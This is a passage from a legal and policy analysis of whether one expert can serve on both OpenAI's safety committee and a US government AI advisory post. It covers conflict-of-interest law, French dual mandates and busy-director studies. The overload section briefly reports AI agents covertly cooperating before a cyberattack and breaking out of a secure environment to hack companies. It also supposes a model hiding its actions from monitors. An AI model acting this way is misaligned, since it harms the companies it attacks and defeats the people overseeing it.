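The safety board seat fails at the first question because it is not a public office. OpenAI's committee has the strongest claim to being one of any safety board described here, because its power to halt a release appears in a signed memorandum with the California Attorney General. But OpenAI's directors created the committee, and halting a release is a decision about the company's own products. The attorney general obtained promises about how the company would use its power, without delegating any state power to it. In the words of an earlier California opinion, "A public officer is not the offspring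 of a contract". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also a private body, and choosing a company's directors is not a sovereign power.

A seat on a developer's safety board does not become a public office just because the board exists to protect the public. In Florida, the attorney general's office concluded that the executive director of a private nonprofit did not hold a federal civil office, even though the nonprofit served a public purpose and got most of its money from the federal government.

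The panel seat usually fails the second question, for the same reasons that protected LaGuardia and the bioethics council. A part-time adviser's position at CAISI would probably fail it too, because the adviser would be either an ordinary employee or a temporary expert without independent authority.

The third question would be much harder for someone in Christiano's position. None of the bans mentions a developer's safety board, but the duties of the two roles could clash. CAISI could find a danger in a model that OpenAI's committee had already judged safe, and a person who served both might want the two findings to agree. San Diego's shared committee member had much the same problem. The main conflict the doctrine is meant to prevent could therefore arise in the AI case, but the doctrine doesn't apply because the positions aren't public offices.

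The table shows how each ban would treat the two seats.

| Ban | Safety board seat | Government panel seat | Which pairs it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's section 39 and Australia's section 43 | Not covered | Not covered | Seats in both federal houses |
| California's section 1099 | Not a public office | Exempt if only advisory | Two public offices that might clash |
| Florida's article II, section 5(a) | Not a public office | Exempt if only advisory | Generally, any two state, county or municipal offices |
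| US Incompatibility Clause | Not covered | Not an office if only advisory | A federal office and a seat in Congress |
| Australia's section 44(iv) | Not covered | Probably an office of profit if paid and government-appointed | An office of profit and a seat in the federal parliament |

### What would have to change

If a statute let the government panel block the release of a model, its members would hold public offices under California's test, because they could make decisions that bound other people. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably agree, since it has found that advisory commissions lack this power to bind. This doctrine still wouldn't bar a member from sitting on OpenAI's committee, because the committee would remain private.

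Changing the safety board instead is more complicated, because not every law about a safety board would turn its seats into public offices. A law that only required every frontier developer to have a board would regulate companies without giving the boards any state power. But if a statute created the board and let it enforce public safety rules, its seats would be public offices, even if the board were part of a nonprofit. Florida's attorney general treated seats on the governing board of the Alternative Education Institute, a nonprofit corporation within the state's education department, as offices.

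State appointment of the safety board's members would not by itself settle whether they hold a public office. The Florida Supreme Court said in 1954 that neither election nor appointment by the governor is the true test of an office. A state-appointed member who voted only on a company's internal decisions would arguably have no public power. If the government panel remained purely advisory, the case would still fail on the second question, even if the safety board had become a public body.

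If the panel could block releases and the safety board had public duties of its own, each seat would be a public office. The panel might have to overrule the board's approval of a release, and under section 1099 the power to overrule is enough to make two offices incompatible. A rule like California's would then forbid one person from holding both seats, even if that person recused themselves from conflicting decisions.

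The penalty might deprive the government of its own expert, though. Christiano already had his CAISI post when he joined OpenAI's committee, so if both had been incompatible public offices, he would have forfeited the government post and kept his seat at OpenAI. A legislature that wanted to keep its experts would need to set a different penalty.

If the panel member is a sitting legislator, the answer changes in Australia but usually not in the United States. American government lawyers have repeatedly said that members of Congress may serve on advisory commissions, as long as the commissions do not execute the law. In 1983 they approved putting members on a commission to study ocean shipping deregulation because it could only report and recommend. In Florida, Sharyn Smith, an assistant attorney general, likewise advised that a state legislator could serve on the Florida Advisory Council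 on Intergovernmental Relations.

An Australian senator who accepted a paid seat on a government AI panel would probably lose the Senate seat under section 44(iv). Also sitting on a safety board would make no difference, because the section bars combining the panel seat with a seat in parliament. A senator who joined only OpenAI's committee would not breach section 44(iv), since OpenAI's seats are not under the Crown. That might change if a minister began appointing safety board members. Having the company pay the fee would not necessarily prevent disqualification, since Twomey explains that the profit attached to an office can come from a private source.

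## Which conflict-of-interest laws apply instead?

A conflict-of-interest law usually lets a person keep both posts but limits what they can do in the government one, whereas a ban on incompatible offices makes them choose. In the United States, a criminal conflict-of-interest law would have required Paul Christiano, as a federal employee, to stand aside from much of CAISI's work once he became a director of the OpenAI Foundation, even without the Foundation's promise. The law probably also covers some work that the promise didn't clearly address. Canada has a rule that looks more like a ban, though it doesn't apply to many part-time advisers, and Australia relies mainly on disclosure.

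### What section 208 forbids

The American law is section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). It makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take part in their official capacity in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. The same applies if the interest belongs to the official's spouse, minor child or business partner, or to an organisation that the official serves as a director, trustee, officer or employee. Lawyers call these imputed interests, because the law treats them as the official's own.

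The official has to take part "personally and substantially". Giving advice can be enough, so an adviser can break the law without any decision-making power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disqualifying financial interests*, a single contribution to a critical step or active supervision of a junior colleague's work can also be enough. Merely knowing about a matter or handling its paperwork is not enough.

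The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. This requires a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss, whatever the amount. Effects that occur only through the wider economy or depend on speculative events don't count.

### The Foundation's money

One example in the regulations is close to Christiano's situation. An Education Department employee serves unpaid on the board of Kinder World, a fictional nonprofit that applies to the department for a grant. The employee would gain nothing from the decision but still can't take part in reviewing the application, because the grant would affect Kinder World's finances.

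The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit too, and it says it holds "a significant equity stake" in OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company. A government decision that changes the company's value therefore changes the value of that stake, which section 208 treats as if it were Christiano's, whether or not OpenAI pays him.

His observer's seat on the company's board matters less. An observer is not a director, so the law does not treat the company's interests as his just because he holds that seat. This makes little practical difference, because the Foundation's shares already give it a stake in the company.

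Someone could object that a charity cares about AI safety because of its mission, not its money. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted a version of this argument in *Financial Interests of Nonprofit Organizations* (2006). Some employees of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (like CAISI, part of the Commerce Department) sat on the governing council of the American Meteorological Society. The society issued policy statements on subjects the employees were likely to deal with in their government jobs, such as drought and hurricane forecasting. The office concluded that the society did not have a financial interest in a policy merely because it spent money promoting it.

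They drew on a 1970 opinion by William Rehnquist, later the chief justice. A member of the Federal Power Commission had accepted a future job with the National Coal Association while the commission was deciding cases about natural gas, a competing fuel. The association's income depended on how much coal its members produced, but Rehnquist thought the link between any one gas case and that income was too tenuous to count.

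The OpenAI Foundation owns part of an AI company, which is more like owning a coal mine than joining a coal association. These opinions would help its directors a great deal if the foundation only campaigned for safer AI.

Section 208 might apply differently to other safety boards. Another opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel treats a private trust as an "organization" under the section. A trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would therefore have to consider the trust's finances, but a trust that could only choose directors and had no money at stake might have no financial interest to impute to the trustee. The developer's interests might not be imputed to an outside expert on a purely advisory safety committee who is not a director, officer, trustee or employee of the developer. Any continuing fee from the developer could still give the expert a personal financial interest.

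### Which advisers the law covers

Section 208 covers both regular federal employees and special government employees. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Review* (2026), a special government employee is someone the government appoints to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. An expert who advises for ten days a year must therefore follow the same basic rule as a full-time official.

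Federal conflict-of-interest law does not cover stakeholder representatives, who join a panel to speak for an industry or group and are not government employees. Sam Altman's seat on the Homeland Security panel was probably of this kind. Under this exemption, a chief executive with a great deal at stake can face fewer restrictions than an outside director of the same company who joins as an independent expert. The usual defence of this difference is that everyone knows which interests a representative speaks for and can discount the advice.

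The Federal Advisory Committee Act deals with conflicts across a whole panel and doesn't stop any particular person from joining. It requires the membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, with safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. An agency could cite balance as a reason to include someone from a frontier developer, as long as other members brought different views. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the balance requirement.

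The Act covers committees, not individual advisers, so it would not apply to Christiano's CAISI job unless he also sat on a committee.

### When AI policy is a "particular matter"

Section 208 would be easy to avoid if it covered only decisions about named companies. It goes further. A chart in the Office of Government Ethics' *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (2014) separates government work into three levels:

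- matters involving specific parties, such as a contract with one company
- matters focused on a discrete and identifiable class, such as the companies in one industry
- broad matters that affect a large and diverse group of people.

Section 208 excludes only broad matters. The regulations give safety standards for trucks on interstate highways as an example of a particular matter, which the section covers, because the standards focus on an identifiable class. They give a change to the way taxpayers calculate depreciation as an example of a matter too broad to be covered.

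The Office of Legal Counsel read section 208 this broadly in a 1978 opinion, which applied it to general rulemaking. When later asked by letter to review and clarify that conclusion, the office upheld it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Scope of the Term "Particular Matter" Under 18 U.S.C. 208*.

The statute's history supports them. In 1987 and 1988, Congress passed temporary provisions that limited "particular matter" to matters involving specific parties, but only for staff of the Interior Department and the Indian Health Service. It repealed the limit in 1989. Congress would hardly have needed a special rule for those employees if the phrase already had the narrow meaning for everyone.

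Frontier developers are a much smaller and more easily identified class than truck operators, so a security guideline written for them would probably be a particular matter. A national plan for using AI in schools, hospitals and offices probably would not. Cases between these two are harder to classify, such as a standard for every company that sells AI software.

### What Christiano would have to stay out of

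The Foundation promised that Christiano would recuse himself from OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. That promise and section 208 cover some of the same matters, but each also covers some that the other does not.

| Work at CAISI | Does section 208 require recusal? | Does the promise cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an OpenAI model | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Comparing OpenAI's model with competitors' models for a government contract | Almost certainly | Yes |
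| Testing one competitor's model on its own | Usually not | Yes |
| Writing a security guideline for frontier developers | Probably, if it would predictably affect OpenAI's finances | Unclear |
| Advising on AI policy for the whole economy | Probably not | Probably not |

The regulations cover competitors with an example about a contract for a library computer system. A government employee and their spouse own most of DEF Computer Corporation. If DEF bids for the contract, the employee can't help judge any of the bids, because a win for another company is a loss for DEF. If DEF doesn't bid but one of its commercial rivals does, the employee can take part, because any harm the rival's contract might eventually do to DEF's other business is too indirect and speculative to disqualify them.

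Testing only a competitor's model is more like the case where DEF stays out. A bad result might send some customers to OpenAI or make them more nervous about every developer. Rehnquist noted similarly in 1970 that even an actual coal producer's stake in a gas case would depend on the competition between the companies involved.

The argument is weaker in a market with only a few leading developers, where one company's delayed release can be an obvious opportunity for another. A test that could lead the government to replace a supplier with OpenAI would be especially risky. Recusal from every evaluation goes beyond what section 208 usually requires, but it means CAISI doesn't have to predict the commercial effects of each test.

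For guidelines, by contrast, the law may require more than the Foundation promised. CAISI's guidelines are voluntary, so a developer could argue that they don't directly affect its finances. That argument would be plausible for a guideline that companies are likely to ignore, but much less plausible if government buyers were about to require compliance in their contracts, because OpenAI would then have to pay for the changes or risk losing sales.

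This concern is realistic for Christiano, whose statement on joining the board listed "shared safety standards" among the things developers could work towards. At CAISI he might have been able to help write such standards for the government. If they were aimed at frontier developers and had predictable costs for them, section 208 would probably have barred him from that work, whether or not anyone called it "OpenAI-related". The statute may therefore rule out some work that the promised recusal seemed to allow.

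Christiano probably also had to stand aside from OpenAI matters before the announcement, once he was negotiating for the board seat. Section 208 covers an organisation with which an official is negotiating about future employment, and the federal conduct rules count a directorship as employment. There is no evidence that he failed to stand aside, but neither side has said when the talks began or what he was working on at the time.

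### Waivers and the missing facts

An official with a disqualifying interest can still take part if the government grants a waiver in advance. For an ordinary waiver, the official discloses the interest in full, and whoever is responsible for the appointment decides in writing that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. That decision would be hard to justify for the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, though perhaps not impossible if Christiano stood to gain nothing himself.

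Members of advisory panels can get a waiver more easily than other government advisers. If a special government employee sits on a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the agency only has to certify that its need for that person's services outweighs the potential conflict. An agency could plausibly say this about many experts on frontier AI. Because this waiver is limited to committee members, Christiano could not have used it for ordinary advisory work at CAISI.

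Some exemptions also apply without an individual decision. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lets a federal employee on leave from a university work on general matters that affect the university only as one of a class. A similar exemption covers special government employees who serve on advisory committees and have outside jobs, so an academic or engineer can often discuss rules for their whole field. It is less clear that an unpaid director could use this exemption, because it concerns interests that come from employment.

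The statute lets anyone request a copy of an individual waiver, although the agency can withhold some information. The Foundation's announcement doesn't mention a waiver. Its promise of recusal suggests that Christiano had none for OpenAI matters in September, since a waiver could have made recusal unnecessary.

His type of appointment is a bigger unknown. Section 208 would bind him as a regular or special government employee, but not as a genuinely independent contractor. The Foundation gave his title, senior technical adviser, without saying which of these he was. The details of his pay and duties at CAISI are also not public, so it's impossible to say exactly which tasks he would have had to give up.

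### The impartiality rule

A second American rule, section 2635.502 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Personal and business relationships*, 2025), covers relationships that could make an official look biased even where section 208 does not apply. Officials should generally not work on a matter involving specific parties if they have a "covered relationship" with one of those parties and a reasonable person would question their impartiality, but they can ask the agency for permission.

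Suppose the spouse of a Food and Drug Administration employee takes a salaried job at a company seeking approval for an artificial limb. If the approval won't affect the spouse's salary or job, section 208 doesn't apply, but the employee still has to follow the impartiality procedure before working on the application.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, covered relationships include household members and people with whom the official has business dealings. The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2020 guide for its staff also lists organisations in which an employee is active in a personal capacity. That description would fit someone who regularly attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer. The impartiality rule therefore helps to cover observers where rules for directors do not.

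The same guide listed recent former employers and clients, going back one year for career staff and two for political appointees. Christiano left OpenAI's staff in 2021, so that job was too old to count when he joined the government in 2024. But he had only just given up his seat on Anthropic's trust, so he might have needed permission to test Anthropic's models during his first year.

Permission under the impartiality rule cannot replace a waiver under section 208. When a director's organisation has a financial interest in a matter, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) allows the director to take part only with a statutory waiver or exemption. A supervisor at CAISI could not have allowed Christiano to evaluate an OpenAI model without one.

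Supervisors can, however, be stricter than the rules require and withhold work to avoid an appearance of bias, according to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations. This may be how Christiano came to promise to stay out of evaluations of every developer's models, although neither CAISI nor the Foundation has explained the decision.

### Limits on helping OpenAI

Section 208, like the promised recusal, restricts only Christiano's work for the government, so he could still vote in OpenAI's committee on a model that CAISI had tested.

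Section 205 of the same title fills part of this gap. It forbids federal employees from acting as agents or attorneys for others in contracts, investigations and other particular matters in which the United States has an interest. The Environmental Protection Agency once relied on it to tell Van Ee, an employee, not to contact federal agencies about such matters on behalf of volunteer groups. The D.C. Circuit (2000) sided with Van Ee, who was unpaid for this work and was responding to another agency's request for public comments.

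Christiano would have had a much weaker defence if he had negotiated a testing agreement with CAISI on OpenAI's behalf. The restriction is narrower for special government employees, so his type of appointment matters here too.

Federal conduct rules also forbid employees from using nonpublic government information to benefit themselves or anyone else. Christiano could not lawfully tell OpenAI's committee about a confidential weakness that CAISI had found in a competitor's model. But he would still know about it, and it would be hard to prove that something he had learned at CAISI had influenced his vote.

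### Canada's bar on directorships

Section 15 of Canada's Conflict of Interest Act is closer to a ban on incompatible posts. It bars a "reporting public office holder" from being a director or officer of a corporation or other organisation, even if no conflict has arisen. It also bars most outside jobs and paid consulting. Office holders cannot comply by recusing themselves, because the Act prohibits the outside position itself.

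The Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament, can make an exception for a directorship at a charity or other non-commercial organisation if it is compatible with the person's public duties. A Canadian official in Christiano's position could ask for this exception, because the OpenAI Foundation is a charity. The commissioner would then have to decide how much the foundation's charitable status matters when it controls a company that sells AI.

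Reporting public office holders include ministers, ministerial advisers and full-time cabinet appointees. A part-time cabinet appointee is included only if the post comes with an annual salary and benefits. An expert paid a daily fee to attend a panel can therefore keep a company directorship, but the Act's general rules still require them to avoid conflicts and stand aside from affected decisions.

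The Act usually doesn't cover part-time panel members whom a minister appoints without cabinet approval, or ordinary public servants, who have separate conflict-of-interest rules. A technical adviser in a Canadian version of CAISI would probably be an ordinary public servant.

The Act defines a ministerial adviser as someone who holds a position in a minister's office and advises the minister, even if the work is part-time and unpaid. An expert could therefore sit on a developer's board while advising the minister through a panel, but would have to leave the board after moving into the minister's office. This distinction makes some sense if people in the minister's office have more influence, but it means that section 15 does not cover the most common kind of outside AI adviser.

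### Australia's duty to disclose

Australia's Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 has a milder rule. Section 29 requires an official of a Commonwealth entity, such as a federal department or agency, to disclose any "material personal interest" that relates to the entity's affairs, but the Act does not forbid the official to keep that interest.

An ordinary official follows the agency head's instructions on how to disclose and manage the interest. A member of an agency's governing board generally has to leave the meeting while the other members discuss the matter, and can't vote on it unless those members agree. Breaking the duty can have consequences for someone's job, but section 29 does not create a crime like the one in section 208.

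Employees count as officials, so someone in Christiano's position in Australia would have to consider this duty before keeping a seat at OpenAI. Outside consultants and contractors generally do not count. A member of an advisory panel counts if the law treats the member as part of the agency, which can depend on how the government set up the panel.

The phrase "material personal interest" is also open to interpretation. American law clearly treats a nonprofit's financial interests as those of its unpaid director, but section 29 doesn't list whose interests count as an official's own. A director of the OpenAI Foundation would be unwise to rely on this ambiguity and not disclose the role. The Act also separately forbids officials from misusing their position or official information to benefit someone else.

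### How well the rules work in practice

Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. TRAC Reports lists two for fiscal year 2026, though the count probably covers only part of the year. The number could be low because officials usually recuse themselves when they should, or because investigators seldom find out when they don't. Outsiders can't easily observe recusal, because an official recuses by not taking part and often doesn't have to file a written statement.

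In a review published in August 2026, the Office of Government Ethics found that ethics advice given in 2025 by the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, appeared timely and consistent with the law. The department reported no disciplinary action that year for breaches of the conflict-of-interest statutes or conduct rules, and it referred one possible violation to the Justice Department.

Only 27 of 40 sampled new employees had filed their confidential financial disclosures on time. The department also granted three waivers under section 208. Agencies are supposed, when practicable, to consult the ethics office before granting a waiver, but the department did so for only one. It granted another during a government shutdown and consulted the office afterward, as soon as it could. Ethics officials described staff shortages and three changes of senior leadership within five months.

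Results for part-time appointees varied widely. All 13 members of an earthquake advisory committee filed their disclosures before the committee met, 12 of them on time. At FirstNet, which oversees a communications network for emergency services, the department reviewed and certified only three of 11 public disclosures on time, and three of the ten board members missed their ethics training. The review covered the year before Christiano joined OpenAI's board and did not assess CAISI separately. Still, it suggests that the quality of supervision depends a good deal on which part of the department an adviser joins.

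Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, judged the department's leaders much more harshly. In *Corporate Capture at Commerce*, Everson and Pasternak (2026) examined financial disclosures from 112 Trump appointees and judged that 30 of them, about 27%, had significant conflicts. They used a script from the AI model Claude to download the disclosures from a database run by the news organisation ProPublica. They reviewed the forms themselves, looking for "the most egregious conflicts", and checked the officials' jobs and lobbying records.

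The 30 cases are apparent conflicts, not established violations. The count rests on judgement, without stated scoring rules that another team could use to repeat it. Most of the named examples involve former employers and clients. Jeffrey Kessler, for instance, represented more than 50 clients as a lawyer before taking charge of the bureau that enforces export controls. Section 208 mainly covers present interests and future jobs, so a former client may not count unless some financial tie remains.

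Some of the examples show how narrow the statute is. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sold his interest in the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald to trusts that benefit his four adult children. Section 208 treats a minor child's financial interests as the official's own, but not an adult child's. The children's holdings therefore need not trigger the criminal ban, even though Everson and Pasternak say the arrangement worried ethics experts.

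The count also leaves out most people like Christiano, because it covers only Trump appointees senior enough to file public disclosures. Many career scientists and part-time advisers file confidential disclosures or none. The 27% figure is therefore a reason to worry about the department's leadership, but it doesn't measure how often the department's technical advisers have conflicts.

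## Does the overload argument hold for appointed, part-time roles?

Conflict-of-interest rules deal with what an official might gain and hardly address how much time the official has. Someone could disclose every interest and stand aside from every affected decision, but still be too busy to do either job well.

The overload argument against dual mandates is that each job takes most of a working week, so the people who rely on someone holding both get worse service from at least one of the two offices. In elected politics those people are constituents, who usually can't choose someone else until the next election. Rowland reports in *How many jobs should an MP have?* that French critics doubted whether anyone could run a big city well while also serving in parliament.

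The first step of the overload argument is usually false for someone who sits on a safety board and a government advisory panel, because both roles are part-time. The argument is therefore weak over a whole year. It is much stronger for particular weeks, when an accident or a big release makes both bodies need the same person at once.

### What happened when French deputies also ran cities

France is a good place to test the overload argument. Until 2017, members of its National Assembly could also run a city or region, and more than four in five held some local post.

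For the most careful study, *Faut-il abolir le cumul des mandats ?*, Bach (2012) collected deputies' records from 1988 to 2011. For much of that period, the Assembly sat 96 to 135 days a year, and assistants couldn't stand in for a deputy at meetings. Deputies with no local office attended a committee or spoke in the chamber in about 18 weeks a year. Those with a major local office, such as mayor of a city of more than 30,000 people, did so in 3.7 fewer weeks.

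That comparison could understate how much a second office reduces a deputy's work, since people who win two offices may be unusually energetic. Bach looked at deputies who ran for mayor in the middle of their term, and compared the winners with the losers. Winning in a large city cut a deputy's committee attendance by about 45% and speeches in the chamber by about half. In a medium-sized town, the cuts were about 25% and 30%. Attendance was sharply lower among deputies who narrowly won than among those who narrowly lost, which is good evidence that the second job caused the drop.

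Winning a city hall had no effect on how many written questions deputies sent to ministers. These questions often pass on a constituent's complaint, and asking more of them seems to go with winning elections. Among deputies in the governing majority, those who kept their seats had asked about 60% more questions than those who lost them. Committee attendance made no difference to re-election. Overloaded deputies thus kept up the work that voters noticed and dropped the work that mattered more for writing laws.

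Bach estimated that committee attendance would be about a quarter higher if every deputy behaved like those who neither held nor wanted a local office. A ban alone would probably raise attendance by less, because the constitution limits how much work the Assembly can take on. In the upper house, senators with no local position were also more active than those with one, by 40%, according to the French policy research institute IPP (2013).

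Rouban (2012), in *Le cumul des mandats et le travail parlementaire*, found no clear loss of activity among deputies who held a second office. He gave 552 deputies a score from 0 to 8, with a point for each type of activity in which they were among the most active third. Deputies with no second office averaged 3.43 and the rest 2.98, a gap Rouban considered inconclusive because scores varied so widely within both groups. But only 70 deputies had no second office, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the study can't rule out a real effect. Rouban also made no comparison like Bach's between winners and losers.

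François and Weill studied the Assembly of 2002 to 2007 in *Does holding a local mandate alter the activities of deputies?* Deputies with a local office asked more questions and produced fewer notes, but there was no clear difference in the number of laws they worked on. The first two results fit Bach's account reasonably well. However, in *Le cumul de mandats locaux affecte-t-il l'activité des députés français ?*, François and Weill (2014) combined several kinds of work into one efficiency score for each deputy. They found either a small positive link with local office or none, depending on how they defined it.

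Access to staff may explain part of the disagreement. Benjamin Morel, a public law scholar, told a parliamentary inquiry that deputies who could rely on a local administration were sometimes more active than their colleagues, while those without that support did less (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 3*, 2024). He doubted that this was a good use of city employees. The same doubt would apply if a safety board member asked government staff to help read a company's test results.

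The 2017 ban has not settled the matter. Guillaume Marrel, a political scientist, told the same inquiry that the ban's effects were still hard to make out after seven years, because 72% of deputies were replaced in the 2017 election (the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 2* (2024)). Any change in attendance might be due to the newcomers. The law committee of the Sénat (2021) declared that the ban had not achieved what was promised, but that was a political judgement in support of a bill to strengthen parliamentarians' local ties. The attendance records also have gaps. *Les 23 recommandations d’Abel François et d’Olivier Rozenberg* urged the Assembly to start recording who is in the chamber outside the televised questions to ministers.

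The French result most useful for the AI case is that deputies missed many more committee meetings when their second job was a large one, but not clearly more when it was small. Before Bach adjusted for other differences, deputies with a major local office attended about 40% fewer committee meetings than those with none. For deputies with a small one, such as an ordinary seat on a regional council, the gap was about 5%, too small to distinguish from chance. A panel that meets a few times a year is much more like the council seat.

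### Directors who sit on many boards

Company directors are a closer comparison than deputies, because nobody expects directors to work full-time. Their main job, like a safety board's, is to oversee managers who know more about the company than they do.

Fich and Shivdasani (2006) studied large US industrial firms from 1989 to 1995 in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* They called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Firms with busy boards were less profitable and had lower market values relative to their book assets. They were also less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. Share prices tended to rise when a busy director left. When a new seat made a director busy, share prices fell at the companies where that person already sat.

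These results don't prove that busy directors damage companies. Fich and Shivdasani also found that busy directors were more likely to leave after a bad year, so who sits on a board depends partly on how the company is doing. Share prices show what investors believed about a director, and investors could be wrong.

Earlier work by Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003) found no relation between the number of board seats directors held and a firm's valuation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Better Directors or Distracted Directors?* (2017). Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan later studied companies that had just gone public. They counted a board as busy if at least half its directors sat on three or more boards, and they measured valuation and profit a year after listing, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2013). Busy boards added value in these companies,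 apparently because well-connected directors gave good advice.

Hauser (2018) separated cause from effect more cleverly, by studying mergers that abolish a whole board. The directors of that board lose a seat for reasons unrelated to their other companies. Those other companies then became more profitable, which suggests that having more time makes directors better.

A person with one safety board seat and one panel seat would not count as busy under any of these definitions, which start at three boards. Christiano is closer to that threshold. In November, Patel introduced him as the head of the Alignment Research Center, a position he holds in addition to his OpenAI roles.

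The findings on new companies are also less reassuring for a safety board than they look, because busy directors seem to be good at giving advice but worse at supervising. A government panel exists to give advice, so a member with many outside roles may be an asset there. OpenAI's committee, however, can halt a release, and to use that power well its members must read test results closely enough to disagree with the people who wrote them. None of these studies measured safety, so the comparison is limited.

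### A time budget for both roles

The hours that members of OpenAI's committee work don't seem to be public, and Christiano gave no figure when he joined, so most of the table is guesswork. Its only official number is the 130-day limit for special government employees. Anyone with better figures can replace the others, including the assumed working year of 230 days.

| Work | Light year (days) | Heavy year (days) |
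|---|---|---|
| Regular safety committee meetings, with reading | 12 (12 meetings, 1 day each) | 48 (24 meetings, 2 days each) |
| Other board meetings | 6 (6 meetings, 1 day each) | 24 (12 meetings, 2 days each) |
| Reviewing major releases | 8 (4 releases, 2 days each) | 40 (8 releases, 5 days each) |
| Responding to incidents | 4 (1 incident, 4 days) | 30 (3 incidents, 10 days each) |
| **Safety board total** | **30** | **142** |
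| Government advice | 20 | 130 |
| **Both roles** | **50** | **272** |

When both roles are light, they take less than a quarter of the person's working time combined. If one is heavy and the other light, they take about 160 days, which is a lot but still fits in a working year. They exceed a full working year, by 42 days, only when both are heavy at once.

These totals leave out the person's main job. Kolter, the committee's chair, also runs a university department. For someone with a full-time post elsewhere, even the lighter year's total means finding ten weeks for extra work, and that strain would not depend much on whether the extra roles were a safety board and a government panel. A professor with a panel seat and two company boards could be just as overloaded. A ban on this one pair of roles would still allow that professor's workload, while barring a retired engineer who has no other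 commitments.

A regular, full-time government employee, by contrast, would spend all 230 days on the government job and have to fit the safety board into evenings, weekends and leave. That is close to the classic dual mandate. Christiano could fit either description, since the terms of his CAISI post aren't public.

### Who loses if a member is too busy?

The third step of the argument is about constituents, and appointed experts don't have any. If a panel member stops reading the papers, the government gets worse advice from one of several people and can appoint someone else. The OpenAI Foundation's board can likewise change who sits on the committee. Neither has to wait for an election, and no constituents go unrepresented in the meantime.

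This difference is real, but it matters less than it first seems to. The deputies Bach studied neglected committee work because their voters couldn't see it and the harm was spread across the whole country. A neglected safety review would also mostly harm outsiders, who see even less of the work. Once volunteers started publishing deputies' attendance, voters could at least look it up, but the public has no comparable record for a safety committee. The company could replace an inattentive member, but it may not always mind having one.

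One could also argue that holding both roles saves time. François and Weill pointed out that a deputy can learn things in local office that are useful in parliament. Similarly, a person who already understands how a frontier model works doesn't have to learn it again for the second job. But this applies mainly to general knowledge, because the member can't take confidential results from one body to the other.

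### When both bodies need the same person in the same week

The worst problem is scheduling conflicts, which annual totals don't show. Someone with 160 days of work in a 230-day year has plenty of spare time over the year, but it doesn't help if both bodies need them on the same Monday.

Suppose each role has eight very busy weeks a year. If those weeks fell at random, they would overlap for only about one week a year (8 × 8 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.2), but if the same events made both roles busy, all eight could coincide. The same event often creates work for both an AI developer's safety board and a government panel, whereas a deputy who is also a mayor faces demands that are mostly unrelated, such as a budget vote in Paris and a flood at home.

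An expert with both roles could have had urgent work from each throughout much of the summer of 2026. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the aftermath of the July attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had to work out what its agents had done and members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent it from happening again. Anthropic's agents had also broken out of a supposedly secure environment and hacked into companies, so the government had more than one developer to think about. By mid-August the White House had announced a framework for testing frontier models.

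Model releases add to the workload. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that OpenAI launched its Astra model the week before Christiano joined the board, while questions about the agents were still open. If a new incident had occurred during the release review, the committee would have had two urgent jobs of its own before any government request.

Politicians have partly solved this kind of clash by changing the calendar. Since 1995 the French Assembly has tried to hold most of its meetings between Tuesday and Thursday, and Bach suspects this was meant to make second offices easier to hold. The old complaint about absences from the European Parliament was also partly about timetables. A safety board can schedule its ordinary meetings around a panel's, but it can't choose when an accident will need its members' attention.

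Colleagues can usually cover for an absent member, but this is harder when the absent member is the one who understands the problem. If a model has started hiding what it is doing from its monitors, a committee with a lawyer, a former executive and one alignment researcher can't simply carry on without the researcher. A replacement would need the right expertise and quick access to confidential material, and many people with that expertise already work for a developer.

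Christiano expects the pressure to get worse. In his statement, he argued that AI systems might fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. He thinks that within six months of that, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has in almost a decade. He calls his timing extremely uncertain, but if he is even roughly right, a committee that now has weeks to consider a model might have days, and the government would want its advisers just as urgently.

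Because Christiano has promised to recuse himself, he would have to stay out of the government's response to an emergency at OpenAI. He wouldn't be overloaded, since he could give OpenAI's committee his full attention, but CAISI would have to manage without him when his knowledge was most useful. An emergency that affected several developers could be harder on him, because the government might still want his help with general guidance while OpenAI's committee dealt with its own part.

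## Does the divided-loyalty argument hold for appointed roles?

The divided-loyalty argument holds only in part for appointed roles, but it holds up better than the overload argument because two bodies can make conflicting demands even on someone with plenty of free time. Appointed experts have no voters to betray, but they can owe legal duties to both bodies at once, and they might be lenient towards a company whose board they sit on.

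### Three kinds of divided loyalty

The politicians who debated dual mandates often ran three different conflicts together.

Divided loyalty can mean a conflict between two electorates. If a province and the federal government disagreed over who should pay for a railway, a politician elected to both legislatures might have to disappoint one group of voters. Christiano doesn't have this problem, because nobody elected him to OpenAI's committee or to CAISI, and neither position represents a place. The nearest equivalent is a stakeholder representative, who still has only one constituency.

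Divided loyalty can also be a conflict between two legal duties. A lawyer who acted for both the buyer and the seller of a house would owe each of them the best possible price, and even an honest lawyer couldn't do both. This kind of conflict doesn't depend on being elected, so it can affect appointed people just as much.

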